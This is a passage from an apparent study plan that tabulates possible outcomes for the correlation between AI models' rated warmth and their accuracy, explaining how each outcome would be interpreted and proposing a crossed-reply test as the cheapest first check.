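| The correlation holds across methods but disappears when warmth raters can't tell which answers are right | Correct answers leak into warmth ratings, which is an artefact for users who couldn't tell either |
| It survives blind rating but disappears among models of the same developer and age | Common cause |
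| It disappears only after adjustment for size | Undecided until models of different sizes with the same training are compared |
| It appears on leaderboards but not in the wider sample | Selection |
| More capable versions become warmer on every measure, including blind ratings | Capability makes models warmer |
| Impairing the understanding of people lowers warmth and the scores on problems about people, but not arithmetic | Shared capacity |
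| Warmer versions become less accurate than the controls, even though warm models are more accurate on average | Warmth costs accuracy, and differences between models hide it |
| The interval includes both zero and a correlation large enough to matter | No verdict |

Several of these outcomes could occur together. For example, the correlation might fall from 0.50 to 0.30 with blind raters and to 0.10 among models of the same developer and age. Each figure would have a wide interval, but the differences between them would be somewhat more precise because all three come from the same 60 models, so much of the chance variation cancels out.

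The test with crossed replies costs the least and needs no training, so a small research group could start there. If raters didn't rate replies as warmer for being correct, that result alone would make the existing correlations between warmth ratings and answer-key scores easier to believe.
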